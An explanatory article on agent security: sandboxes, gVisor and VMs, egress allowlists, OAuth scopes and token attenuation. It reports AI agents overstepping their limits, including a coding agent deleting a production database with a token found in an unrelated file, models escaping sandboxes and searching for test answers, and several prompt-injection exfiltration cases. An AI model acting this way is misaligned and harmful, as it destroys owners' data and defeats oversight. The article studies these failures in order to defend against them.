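# Sandboxes, scoped permissions and credential brokers for AI agents with broad account access

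## What a container limits and what a credential permits

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses a tool, such as a shell, a mailbox or a cloud service, reads the result, and chooses again until it has finished the task. To be of much use in an office or a software company, an agent needs access to the accounts that hold people's correspondence, source code and running systems. That access can save the owner hours of work, but it also allows the agent to leak, alter or delete much of what the owner has. Engineers reduce this risk mainly by running the agent's code in a sandbox and by limiting the agent's credentials. A sandbox is an environment that restricts the files, processes and network addresses the code can reach; a container is the best-known kind. A credential is a secret or signed token that a service accepts as proof that a request is authorized.

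Sandboxes and credentials act in different places, though discussions of agent security often conflate them. A program perfectly confined to its container can still use a credential to delete ten years of messages from a remote mail server.

### How a request becomes a tool call

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case in which a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves some messages and writes to the disk. For each operation, the model only emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation and puts the result back into the conversation, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains.

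In the email case, the program that hosts the model gives it a list of tools, describing each one and the arguments it takes. The model produces a call to the mail-search tool with some search words. The host program reads the call, attaches the credential the mail service requires and sends the request. The mail service returns the matching messages, and the host adds them to the text the model uses to choose its next call, so that text now includes whatever the senders wrote.

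A single action can therefore involve four parties: the user who set the task, the model that chose the call, the program that holds the credential and the service that carries out the call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to this separation, because older access controls mostly assumed that the party choosing an action was also the party entitled to take it. The number of possible calls is large and growing. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common format for offering tools to agents.

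### Why a token works for whoever holds it

A service that receives a request must determine who sent it (authentication) and whether the sender is allowed to do what it requests (authorisation). Many services determine both by checking a single token, usually a bearer token. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, defines one as a token that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as anyone else who has it. The holder does not have to prove anything else, such as control of a cryptographic key.

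The client puts the token in a header of its request. The service refuses the request if the token is malformed, expired or revoked, or if the request needs higher privileges than the token carries. Otherwise it serves the request. This procedure does not establish whether the sender is the person who first obtained the token, or what the sender is trying to achieve. Its advantages are that a service does not have to handle many different login methods and an issuer can make tokens that expire quickly (the standard's sample token lasts 3,600 seconds). However, anyone who copies a token gains its powers, so the standard requires tokens to be protected in storage and in transit.

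In an incident that AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates to 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a firm that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* gives the account of the founder, Jer Crane. He says the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm's cloud provider. It used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it gave full access to Railway's API. One call deleted the database and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume. Crane says the call took nine seconds.

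Railway's account agrees on the essential point. Its interface had always worked on the principle "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", Abdelwahab wrote on the company's blog, and it handled the agent's call as it would have handled one from an automated deployment script. Human users could reverse a deletion made in the dashboard within 48 hours, but the interface had no such window. Railway recovered the data and, as ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports, extended the 48-hour window to the interface. Crane also published the agent's written "confession", in which it said it had guessed. A model's explanation after the fact is poor evidence of what produced the call, but the facts about the token and the interface do not depend on it.

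### Two questions about an agent

A sandbox limits what an agent's code can touch on the machine where it runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes sandboxing for agents as running each component with explicit limits: a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, controlled environment variables and only the credentials that someone deliberately grants.

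A sandbox has almost no control over what a remote service does with an agent's request. Suppose an agent in a well-built container holds a valid administrator's token and sends a request to delete a database. If the network rules permit the destination, the request goes through and the cloud provider deletes the database on its own computers, outside the container. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes the same reservation about the company's desktop product Cowork, which runs the agent's code in a virtual machine. The design confines a misbehaving model to the one folder the user has shared, but only "until the user adds connectors", meaning links to outside accounts.

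A narrow credential without a sandbox is also incomplete protection. An agent running directly on its owner's laptop with a read-only token for one code repository cannot use that token to change the repository, but its code can still erase the owner's documents or read other credentials on the disk. In the PocketOS incident, an unprotected file on the machine gave the agent authority over a cloud account. The container and the credential therefore need separate limits, but a weakness in either can undermine the other.

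### Least privilege and effective authority

Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, provide the standard for judging these designs. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires, chiefly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority, which requires a dependable way of identifying the source of each request.

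Applying least privilege requires a way to describe how much authority an agent has. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an operation paired with the resource it acts on, such as (read, this mailbox) or (delete, that database). An agent's effective authority at a given time is the set of all such pairs it can cause to happen, whether directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. This authority does not depend on what anyone meant to grant. Crane meant to grant control of web domains, but the agent's effective authority included deleting the production volume as soon as it could read the file containing the token.

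Write A for an agent's effective authority and N for the pairs that its present task needs. The task can succeed only if A contains all of N, and least privilege asks that A contain nothing more. The surplus, A minus N, does nothing for the task and lies open to any mistake or attack. Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, the code-hosting service. If a user connects an agent with one of GitHub's older, broad access tokens, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, in every repository the user can reach. A request to summarise the open issues of one repository needs two read-only tools on that repository. For a user with 50 repositories, and counting each tool as one operation on each of them, A holds about 2,000 pairs and N holds two. (The 50 is an assumption for the sake of the sum, and some tools will not apply to every repository.)

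Excess permissions of this kind existed long before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities on several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and another study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. People and scripts leave most of their excess permissions unused, which is partly why the excess persists, but agents may be more likely to use them. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have been enough.

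The harder problem is that N changes with the task. The maker of a phone app can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent has only a sentence from its user to work from. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment saying the work is done on a particular issue in GitLab, another code-hosting service. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different policy, and by then it has read text from the page that an outsider may have written. A token fixed in advance will be too narrow for some tasks or too broad for others.

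Complete mediation is also weaker for agents than it sounds. Railway's interface checked the agent's request and confirmed that the token allowed it to delete volumes, but nothing in the request showed that the task concerned a test environment. Agents that use a web browser pose a further problem because they act through clicks and keystrokes. A rule can't sensibly permit or forbid a click at a given point on the screen, because the button there might open a message or delete it.

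### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm with authority that it properly holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account, which describes an episode some eleven years earlier at the time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

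Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own installation, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Neither the compiler nor the access check contained an obvious bug. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both names an object and authorises its use. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to write to it.

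In prompt injection, text that an agent reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a variant of the confused deputy problem, since the attacker gets the agent to act with the user's authority. Parkinson and colleagues recount a case in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent used the user's valid token for every request.

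Hardy's remedy only partly works for language models. His compiler wrote statistics in one place in its code and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right ticket to each. A language model receives its user's request and the stranger's text in one stream, and often it should act on both. For example, an agent summarising an issue may find that it depends on a second one and usefully summarise that too. Distinguishing a helpful discovery from a hostile order requires tracking where each instruction came from, which Christodorescu and colleagues judge that current agent systems do poorly.

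### Where harm comes from

Anthropic distinguishes between harm from outsiders, from users and from the model itself. Users may intend damage or may run a destructive command they do not understand. The model may do something harmful that nobody requested, either through a plain error or through an overeager action, a step taken in good faith to complete the task but beyond what the user authorised. The deletion at PocketOS looks like an overeager action. Anthropic reports that its own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, so improving the model does not remove the risk.

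Real cases do not always fit under one source. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the employee's file of Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent followed these instructions in 24 of 25 runs. An outsider wrote them, but the user submitted them, so a defence that checks for departures from the user's wishes would have found none.

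Training does lower the odds of damage. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Anyone who knows a user's email address can make a hundred attempts, and these figures come from the model's own developer. Limits on files, networks and credentials instead cap the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its access, whichever of the three sources causes it.

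### An invented example: the failed export

Later sections return to the following invented example. A small company sells stock-keeping software. A customer emails the owner that the nightly export of her data has failed three times in a row. The owner tells an AI assistant to find the cause, fix it and reply to the customer. The export job crashes whenever a product name contains an apostrophe, and a two-line code change will fix it.

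| Step | What the task needs | What the owner's full login also allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read the complaint | Read one email thread | Read, forward or delete all mail |
| Find the fault | Read the export job's logs | Read or delete databases and stored files |
| Correct the code | Write to one repository | Change or delete every repository |
| Redeploy | Update the export job | Stop other services, create new users, run up charges |
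| Reply | Send one message to the customer | Write to anyone in the owner's name |

An assistant in a container with no accounts cannot do this task, because the thread, the logs, the repository and the running export job all sit on other companies' computers, and each company requires a credential. If the owner pasted in the email, the log and the code, the assistant could reproduce the crash and propose the two-line fix. This arrangement is safe and sometimes sensible, but the owner would still have to fetch the material, install the fix and send the reply.

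With the owner's full logins, the assistant can do everything, including all that the right-hand column lists. By the GitHub calculation above, the code account alone could add thousands of operations unrelated to the apostrophe. Each source of harm could arise here. The customer's email might contain hidden instructions or come from someone who is not a customer. The assistant might notice an untidy database table while reading the logs and decide to remove it. The owner, in a hurry, might say "clean up whatever is causing this".

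Granting only the permissions in the middle column is the obvious course, but it has two problems. Nobody can list them all at the start, because the assistant has to read the logs to find out which repository needs the change. These permissions also allow more than the column shows. The corrected code will run in the cloud under the export job's own credential, which must be able to read customers' data for the export to work. An assistant that is allowed to write and deploy that code can therefore reach the data without ever holding the credential.

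## Containers and virtual machines

The code that an assistant writes to fix the failed export has to run before anyone deploys it, at least to check that an apostrophe no longer crashes the job. If it runs on the owner's laptop, it can open whatever the owner can open. To open a file or a network connection, a program makes a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which either performs the operation or refuses it. A sandbox limits what the program can reach by controlling its interactions with the kernel. Sandboxes differ in which kernel handles the system calls, and therefore in how much an attacker gains from a single flaw in that kernel.

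### From restricted programs to separate machines

The lightest kind of sandbox runs the program on the computer's ordinary kernel, which blocks its access to certain files and connections. macOS includes a framework for this called Seatbelt, and a common choice on Linux is bubblewrap. According to the Arch Linux manual page *BWRAP(1)*, bubblewrap gives a program an empty file system, to which the user adds the folders the program may see. This file system disappears when the last process in the sandbox ends. bubblewrap's developers call it a toolkit for building sandboxes and say it has no security policy of its own, so the protection depends on which folders and connections someone adds.

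A container relies on similar kernel features and adds a packaged file system with its own programs and libraries. From the inside it looks like a separate computer, but it shares the host's kernel with everything else on the host. According to gVisor, an open-source project that offers an alternative, a program in a container is "only one system call away from host compromise". An engineer can block the system calls that a program does not need, which works well for a program with one fixed job. But an agent may compile code and later start a test database, and a filter that allows both leaves most of the kernel exposed.

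In 2026, a flaw named Copy Fail showed how much container isolation depends on that shared kernel. According to the security company Bugcrowd, the flaw affected all major Linux distributions since 2017 and let an ordinary process inside a container take control of the host. An AI system built by the security firm Theori found it in about an hour from a single prompt. Bugcrowd listed sandboxes for AI-written code among the systems at highest risk and advised their operators to move to gVisor or small virtual machines.

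gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. Its developers rewrote the Linux system calls from scratch in Go, a language that rules out many memory errors, and the result runs as an ordinary application. Suppose a program in the sandbox asks for its own process number. gVisor looks the number up in a table of its own and returns it, and the host's kernel plays no part. Other requests do need something from the host, and for those gVisor makes a limited set of calls itself, without ever passing the program's call straight through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit gVisor and the host's kernel together, and the two share no code. The price is that a program can't use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not rebuilt. gVisor's own security record lists several kernel flaws that the design stopped. It also lists one weakness, since patched, that gVisor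 shared with ordinary containers, in the code that prepares a container's files.

A virtual machine goes further by giving the guest system its own complete kernel, inside a boundary that the processor's hardware enforces. The guest can get out only through a small set of events handled by a program called a hypervisor. gVisor's developers, who have reason to favour their own design, call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation. The drawback is overhead, because the host has to set aside memory for each machine and start a full operating system. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide for users of Claude Code, recommends a virtual machine where a security policy requires separate kernels, and mentions microVMs such as Firecracker.

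A stronger boundary does not change what a program can do with the resources inside it. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program keeps access to everything the sandbox can access, whether that is a folder, a database or a token.

### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network, because an agent can use unrestricted access to one to get around limits on the other. An agent compromised by a prompt injection can read the owner's login keys and send them out over an open network. If its file access is unrestricted, it can alter a program or startup file that the owner's system will later run outside the sandbox, where no network limit applies.

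A sandbox usually restricts network access through a proxy, a relay that carries its traffic. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct route to the internet. Its connections go to a proxy that runs on the user's machine but outside the sandbox, and the proxy checks each requested hostname against an egress allowlist, the list of permitted destinations. The list starts empty, and when a command first needs a new host, Claude Code normally asks the user, who can allow it for one session or permanently.

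A sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds. By default, it can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials. Users can block it from reading particular files or their whole home directory, but the product has no built-in list of credential files to hide. With the default settings, the network limit is therefore the main protection for secrets on the disk.

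Both halves also interfere with ordinary work, so people make exceptions. Most database drivers do not use the proxy, so they cannot connect even to an approved host. Docker does not work in the sandbox at all. A user can exempt a command, which then runs with the user's full access to files and network. Anthropic warns that an exemption can be broader than it looks. If the exempted tool acts on a file in the project folder, the agent can write that file and so control what runs outside the sandbox.

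### Anthropic's three deployments

Anthropic has described how it contains three of its products. The designs differ mostly because of where the code runs and who the users are. The table shows the designs as Anthropic described them, with Claude Code's sandbox turned on and Cowork running on the user's own computer.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the user's machine | Virtual machine on the user's machine |
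| Files within reach | Those of the current session | Most of the disk to read, the project folder to write | The folder the user selects and a settings folder |
| Who approves exceptions | Nobody | The user, or a classifier in some modes | Nobody for code inside the machine |
| What is exposed | Anthropic's infrastructure and other customers, if the container fails | The project, and whatever exceptions admit | The selected folder |

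In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, the model can run code in a container that lasts for a single session. No code runs on the user's computer. Anthropic says that this keeps the potential damage minimal but puts an equally low limit on the agent's usefulness, since the agent has no lasting workspace and cannot see the user's files. To prepare for launch, the company mostly did traditional security work to keep customers isolated from each other and from its own systems.

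Claude Code began with no sandbox. It could read files freely but asked the user before each write, shell command or network connection. Anthropic reasoned that its users, as developers, could judge shell commands. Within weeks, it found that users were tiring of the prompts, about 93% of which they approved. It added a sandbox so that commands inside the boundary could run without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

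The 84% figure measures the reduction in permission prompts, and Anthropic published no matching figure for harmful actions. The reduction is still relevant to safety, because a person who sees sixteen prompts instead of a hundred may read them. The sandbox is off by default, and it does not run on Windows outside the Windows Subsystem for Linux. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default continues without the sandbox. The sandbox also covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and connected tool servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. Anthropic therefore advises against relying on the sandbox for unattended work, and recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a stand-alone version of the sandbox.

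When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may also ask to run it again outside. Depending on the mode, the user or a second model decides whether to allow this, or the command runs without approval. An organisation can remove this option and make Claude Code refuse to start without a sandbox, but some tools then no longer work.

When the sandbox takes effect also matters. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code ran code from a downloaded project before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, the program read the project's settings at startup, and those settings could include commands. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before reading them. All three flaws arose because the product let an outsider's file take effect before the boundary was in place, not because the sandbox technology failed.

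Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their approval. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component outside it could grant an exception. The user chose a folder to share and could make it read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Credentials stayed in the host computer's credential store. This was the cleanest of the three designs, but if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork could not respond at all, even to help the user fix the problem.

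Anthropic then moved the agent loop, the program that calls the model and passes its requests to the tools, from the virtual machine to the host, leaving only code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal, but much now runs outside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's documentation for the desktop application, the file tools, web fetching and connections to outside accounts run on the user's device, where approval prompts, administrators' policies and the allowlist govern them. These controls can be sound, but some of them again rely on the user's judgement, which the original design had avoided.

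In July 2026 security researchers at Accomplish AI reported a more serious problem with the local version. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), the Mac version gave the virtual machine write access to the host's entire disk and relied on the guest's kernel to hide the disk from the agent. Anthropic had written that only shared folders were visible to the virtual machine. A flaw in the guest's kernel was enough to expose the disk, and in the researchers' demonstration the agent read and wrote files all over the Mac without any permission prompt. The researchers estimated that about 500,000 users were affected. Anthropic closed the report without a fix. Newer versions of Cowork avoid the problem by running in the cloud by default, but people who run it locally remain exposed.

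The hypervisor was not breached in that case. The weakness came from attaching the whole disk, which left the guest's kernel as the only barrier and removed most of the advantage of having two kernels. Anyone assessing a virtual machine for an agent should therefore check what the host has mounted in it, including parts the agent is not supposed to see. According to the same news report, OpenAI's models had earlier left their sandboxed environment during a security test. That incident, in July 2026, ended in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face.

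Cowork has come to resemble claude.ai since moving to the cloud. According to Anthropic's support pages, the agent loop and the code now both run by default in a temporary sandbox on the company's servers, but a cloud session can still use the local files, local tool servers, browser and screen on the user's computer if the desktop application is open and connected.

### The pasted prompt

The internal exercise of February 2026, described in the previous section, is the best argument for isolation. An employee pasted in a prompt that a researcher had disguised as routine work, and in 24 of 25 runs Claude Code sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic's defences in the model are designed to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction, so nothing looked out of place. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given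 the same script would have done the same.

Limits on file or network access work regardless of intent. If the credential file is outside the folders the agent's code can open, the code can't read it and has nothing to send. If the code can read the file but the outside address isn't on the allowlist, the proxy refuses the connection. Either limit would have been enough, and having both protects against a mistake in one. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the credentials from being sent out.

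This conclusion is an inference, since Anthropic reports no second set of runs with the limits in force. It seems safe, because the outcome would not have depended on the model's choices. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate applies to that prompt and not to such attacks in general.

How well a sandbox protects against an attack depends on its configuration. Under Claude Code's present defaults, a sandboxed command could still have read the credential file. The network limit would have stopped the transfer only until the user approved the new address, and the attacker had already deceived the user. Stopping this kind of attack requires a boundary that the user cannot lift during the session. Claude Code offers a strict allowlist that refuses unknown hosts without asking, and administrators can fix the permitted destinations for a whole organisation.

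After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat to discuss it. A colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, so the team added a distinctive marker to the discussion that would let them notice if an agent picked up the text.

### What an allowlist entry grants

An egress allowlist blocks traffic to unapproved destinations, but it does much less to stop data from reaching outsiders through an approved service that they also use. This problem affected Cowork shortly after its release. Apostol (2026) reported the flaw on 16 January in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, by which time Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was preparing changes to the virtual machine.

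Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's API because the product needs it to call the model. The API also lets customers upload files to their accounts. In the reported attack, a malicious document in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy checked the destination, which was on the allowlist, and allowed the upload. Anthropic remarks that the data left even though the sandbox had worked perfectly.

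The company had thought of the list as a set of addresses that were safe to contact. It now regards each entry as a grant of every function the address offers. Allowing a domain expands effective authority to include every operation that any credential in the sandbox can unlock on any resource there, even if the credential doesn't belong to the user. In the Cowork case, the attacker supplied the token, so an audit of the owner's tokens would have found nothing wrong.

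Anthropic fixed this by checking whose request it was as well as where it was going. When a Cowork session starts, the virtual machine receives a session token. A new proxy inside the machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects a request with an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, which closes a second way out. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other paying customer's, and only the virtual machine can identify the session's token.

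This fix works because one company runs both the agent and the destination, and because each session has exactly one legitimate token. Few other allowlist entries are so simple. By default, Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks connections based on the hostname the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so it cannot distinguish downloads from uploads. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leave, and suggests that users with stricter needs run their own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. Even with such a proxy, checking the token would not have prevented the GitHub incident in the previous section, because the agent published its user's private repositories with the user's own valid token. To prevent that, a filter would have to check each request against the repositories and operations the task required.

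For the failed export, the assistant needs to reach the mail service, the code host and the cloud provider. An allowlist of those three services keeps it from contacting an unknown server. The assistant could still email the customer database to someone, publish it in a new repository or copy it into a stranger's cloud storage, because all three can be done through approved addresses.

Anthropic also concludes from the Cowork case that custom security components deserve more suspicion than established ones. The hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's system call filter had been dependable, while the company's own allowlist proxy failed. The later Mac finding partly supports this, since Anthropic chose to attach the whole disk. But that attack also required a flaw in Linux, which is very well established, and Copy Fail required only a Linux flaw.

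### Activity that isolation hides

Companies commonly install monitoring software on staff computers to record which programs run and which files they open, and to flag suspicious activity. When corporate security teams examined Cowork, they asked why this software could not track the agent's actions. The agent runs inside a virtual machine, and the isolation that confines it also blocks monitoring from the host, where the virtual machine appears as one opaque process.

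Anthropic first let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it concedes is different from live monitoring. *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* describes a fuller stream of events that covers tool calls, the files the agent read or modified, and whether a person or an automatic rule approved each action. For many purposes this record is more useful than a list of processes, because it connects an action to an approval. However, the product being monitored produces this record, so a company that wants an independent view of the agent has to monitor it at the network or in the outside accounts.

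Logs may not give much warning of an attack. Anthropic observes that when a document containing malicious instructions leads an agent to send data through a permitted tool, the log shows a successful, authorised call. The company therefore tries to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, though it does not claim to catch everything.

### What survives when the container is gone

Destroying a container at the end of a session removes the files the agent created there, the programs it installed, any process still running and anything an attacker planted there. The next session starts from a clean copy. This limits how long a compromise of the container itself can last, and it spares the owner the difficult job of finding out what an intruder changed.

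A fresh sandbox does not give an agent a completely clean start if anything carries over from earlier sessions, and useful agents carry over a good deal. Cowork's cloud sandbox is temporary, for example, but Anthropic saves the sessions and files to the user's account so that work can continue on another device. Agents also keep memories, instruction files and shared project folders. If hostile text gets into any of these, the agent reads it again every time it starts. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents retain more between sessions, and proposes scanning the saved material at startup.

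A session that can write to Claude Code's settings files could add commands or tool servers that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. The sandbox blocks writes to the most dangerous of these files. The stand-alone version on Linux, though, protects files that exist when the session begins and may miss those the agent creates later. Anthropic tells users to review such files after an unattended run.

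Deletion also cannot recall anything the agent has sent out, including the user's prompts and the files the agent has read. The model needs these to work, so they go to its provider even when the code runs in a sandbox.

The largest gap is in the accounts themselves. Suppose the assistant repairs the export from an excellent ephemeral container, with logins for the mailbox, the repository and the cloud account. Along the way, it deletes a database table it takes for clutter and creates a new cloud user to get past a permission error. The container disappears a minute later, but the assistant's changes to the accounts remain. The owner wanted the email to the customer and the code change, but the table is also gone and the new user can still log in. The owner can reverse those last two changes only through the cloud provider, and can recover the table only if a copy exists.

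## Scopes, short-lived tokens and the agent's own identity

When the assistant created the stray cloud user while repairing the export, the cloud provider logged the action under the account the assistant was using. If that was the owner's account, a colleague who reads the log a month later cannot tell that software created the user. The way an agent gets its authority therefore affects how much damage it can do, what an investigator can reconstruct, and whether the owner can withdraw its access without changing a password that other programs depend on.

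### Three ways to hold authority

The simplest arrangement is to give the agent the owner's login, which may be a password, a logged-in browser session or an unrestricted key. Security engineers call this impersonation, because the service authenticates the agent as the owner and does not identify it separately.

Under recorded delegation, the agent acts on the owner's authority, but the service issues a separate token to the agent's software and records both parties. The agent can never do more than the owner could, and the token can restrict it further.

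An agent can also have its own account, as a company's backup script does. The account can't reach anything until somebody grants it access.

| | Owner's login | Recorded delegation | Agent's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the service sees | The owner | A program acting for the owner | The agent, as a separate user |
| What the log shows | The owner's name on every action | Both names, if the service writes down both | The agent's name, and the person who asked only if the agent's software passes it on |
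| Upper limit on authority | Everything the owner can do | The part of the owner's authority that the token covers | Whatever people have granted or shared |
| What the owner can revoke | The password or key, for everything that uses it | This agent's grant alone | The account, or any one of its permissions |

Real systems don't fit neatly into these columns. A service may issue a delegated token but log only the user's name, which leaves an investigator no better off than with a shared password.

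Often the access also involves more parties than an owner and one agent. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in five layers of authority: the human user, the operator that configures the agent and supplies its credentials, the orchestrator agent that plans the work, any sub-agents it starts, and the endpoints that carry out the calls. Each layer should pass on no more authority than it received. In the failed export, the owner is both user and operator, and the assistant is the orchestrator. A helper that the assistant starts to search the logs is a sub-agent, and the mail service, code host and cloud provider are endpoints.

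The endpoints also send text back to the agent, including the customer's email. Surapani and colleagues therefore want every action to have a record of who gave authority to whom and a record of where the content that prompted the action came from. A token can carry the record of authority, but the tokens described below contain nothing about the content. A stranger's email can thus prompt the agent to send a service a request with valid credentials, and the token won't show that the email prompted it.

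### An OAuth grant, step by step

Most online services handle delegation through OAuth, a standard that lets a program, called the client, act for a user without learning the user's password. For an AI agent, such as an assistant connected to a company's mail account, the client is the host program that runs the model and makes its calls.

1. The client opens the owner's browser at the mail provider's authorisation server. The web address includes the client's identifier, the scopes it wants and an address to return to.
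2. The owner logs in there and sees a consent page that lists the scopes.
3. If the owner agrees, the server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time authorisation code.
4. The client sends the code directly to the server and receives an access token, and often a refresh token too.
5. The client attaches the access token to each request, and the mail service checks it.
6. When the access token expires, the client trades the refresh token for a new one, without involving the owner.

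The code in step 3 passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. A protection called PKCE makes a stolen code useless. Before step 1, the client generates a random secret and sends the server only a hash of it. In step 4, the client must send the secret itself, which an interceptor does not have. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires agents' clients to use PKCE and to stop if the authorisation server does not advertise support for it.

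A scope is a label, such as "files:read", that the service defines to stand for a set of operations. The access token is valid for the scopes the owner approved, and only until it expires. The refresh token usually lasts much longer, so it is more useful to a thief. For clients that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop programs, the same rules require the authorisation server to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If a thief and the real client both hold a copy, whichever uses it second presents a token that has already been replaced, and the server can detect the theft.

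The grant is much better for the owner than a shared password because it covers only some operations and the owner can cancel it without disturbing anything else. But the owner approved a program, and a language model inside that program chooses which calls to make. The consent page lists what the client may do for as long as the grant lasts and does not mention the failed export.

### Passing authority on

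An agent that hands part of its work to a sub-agent could forward its own token, but the sub-agent would have the same access as the agent, and the service receiving the token couldn't tell them apart. Under OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard (RFC 8693), the agent instead sends its token to a token service, along with a second token that identifies the sub-agent. The token service checks both against its policy and issues a new token for use at a particular service. The new token can identify the user as the source of the authority and the sub-agent as the current actor, and can also list earlier actors.

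The standard also permits an exchange whose result names only the user, which is again impersonation. It doesn't require the new token to have narrower permissions, either. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) rate token exchange as fully able to trace authority back to a person but only partly able to narrow it. Whether a sub-agent gets less authority than its parent depends on the token service's policy.

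#### Tokens bound to a key

A key-bound token, unlike a bearer token, contains the fingerprint of a cryptographic key, and its holder has to prove possession of the matching private key. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't use it without that key. Mutual TLS requires the proof when the holder opens a connection, while DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession) requires the holder to sign a small statement for each request.

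This protection depends on keeping the private key where the agent's code can't read it. Otherwise, a thief can take the key and the token together. Dantuluri and Sundi found the same limit in their own system, where a stolen token worked once the attacker could also present the victim's machine identity. A key gives no protection against prompt injection, because the hijacked agent sends its harmful request through its own client, which signs it like any other. As Surapani and colleagues put it, proof of possession does not show that the model chose the tool for an authorised purpose.

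#### Attenuation

Some token formats let the holder derive a weaker token without asking the issuer. Macaroons, a format from 2014, do this with a keyed hash, a function that combines a key and a message into a short string that nobody can compute without the key. The issuer has a secret key K and starts the chain. Each later line adds a restriction:

```
T0 = HMAC(K,  token identifier)
T1 = HMAC(T0, "read only, export job's logs")
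T2 = HMAC(T1, "expires at 14:10")
```

The assistant gives its sub-agent the text of the restrictions and T2, and keeps T0 and T1 to itself. The sub-agent can add a further restriction by using T2 as the key, but it cannot remove the time limit, because that would require T1, which it cannot compute from T2. Any later recipient can likewise add restrictions but not remove them. The service holds K, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that every restriction is met.

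A restriction on a token is useful only if the service that checks the token can interpret it. If a cloud provider's software has no category for "export job's logs", it can't limit access to those logs, and a careful provider would refuse the token.

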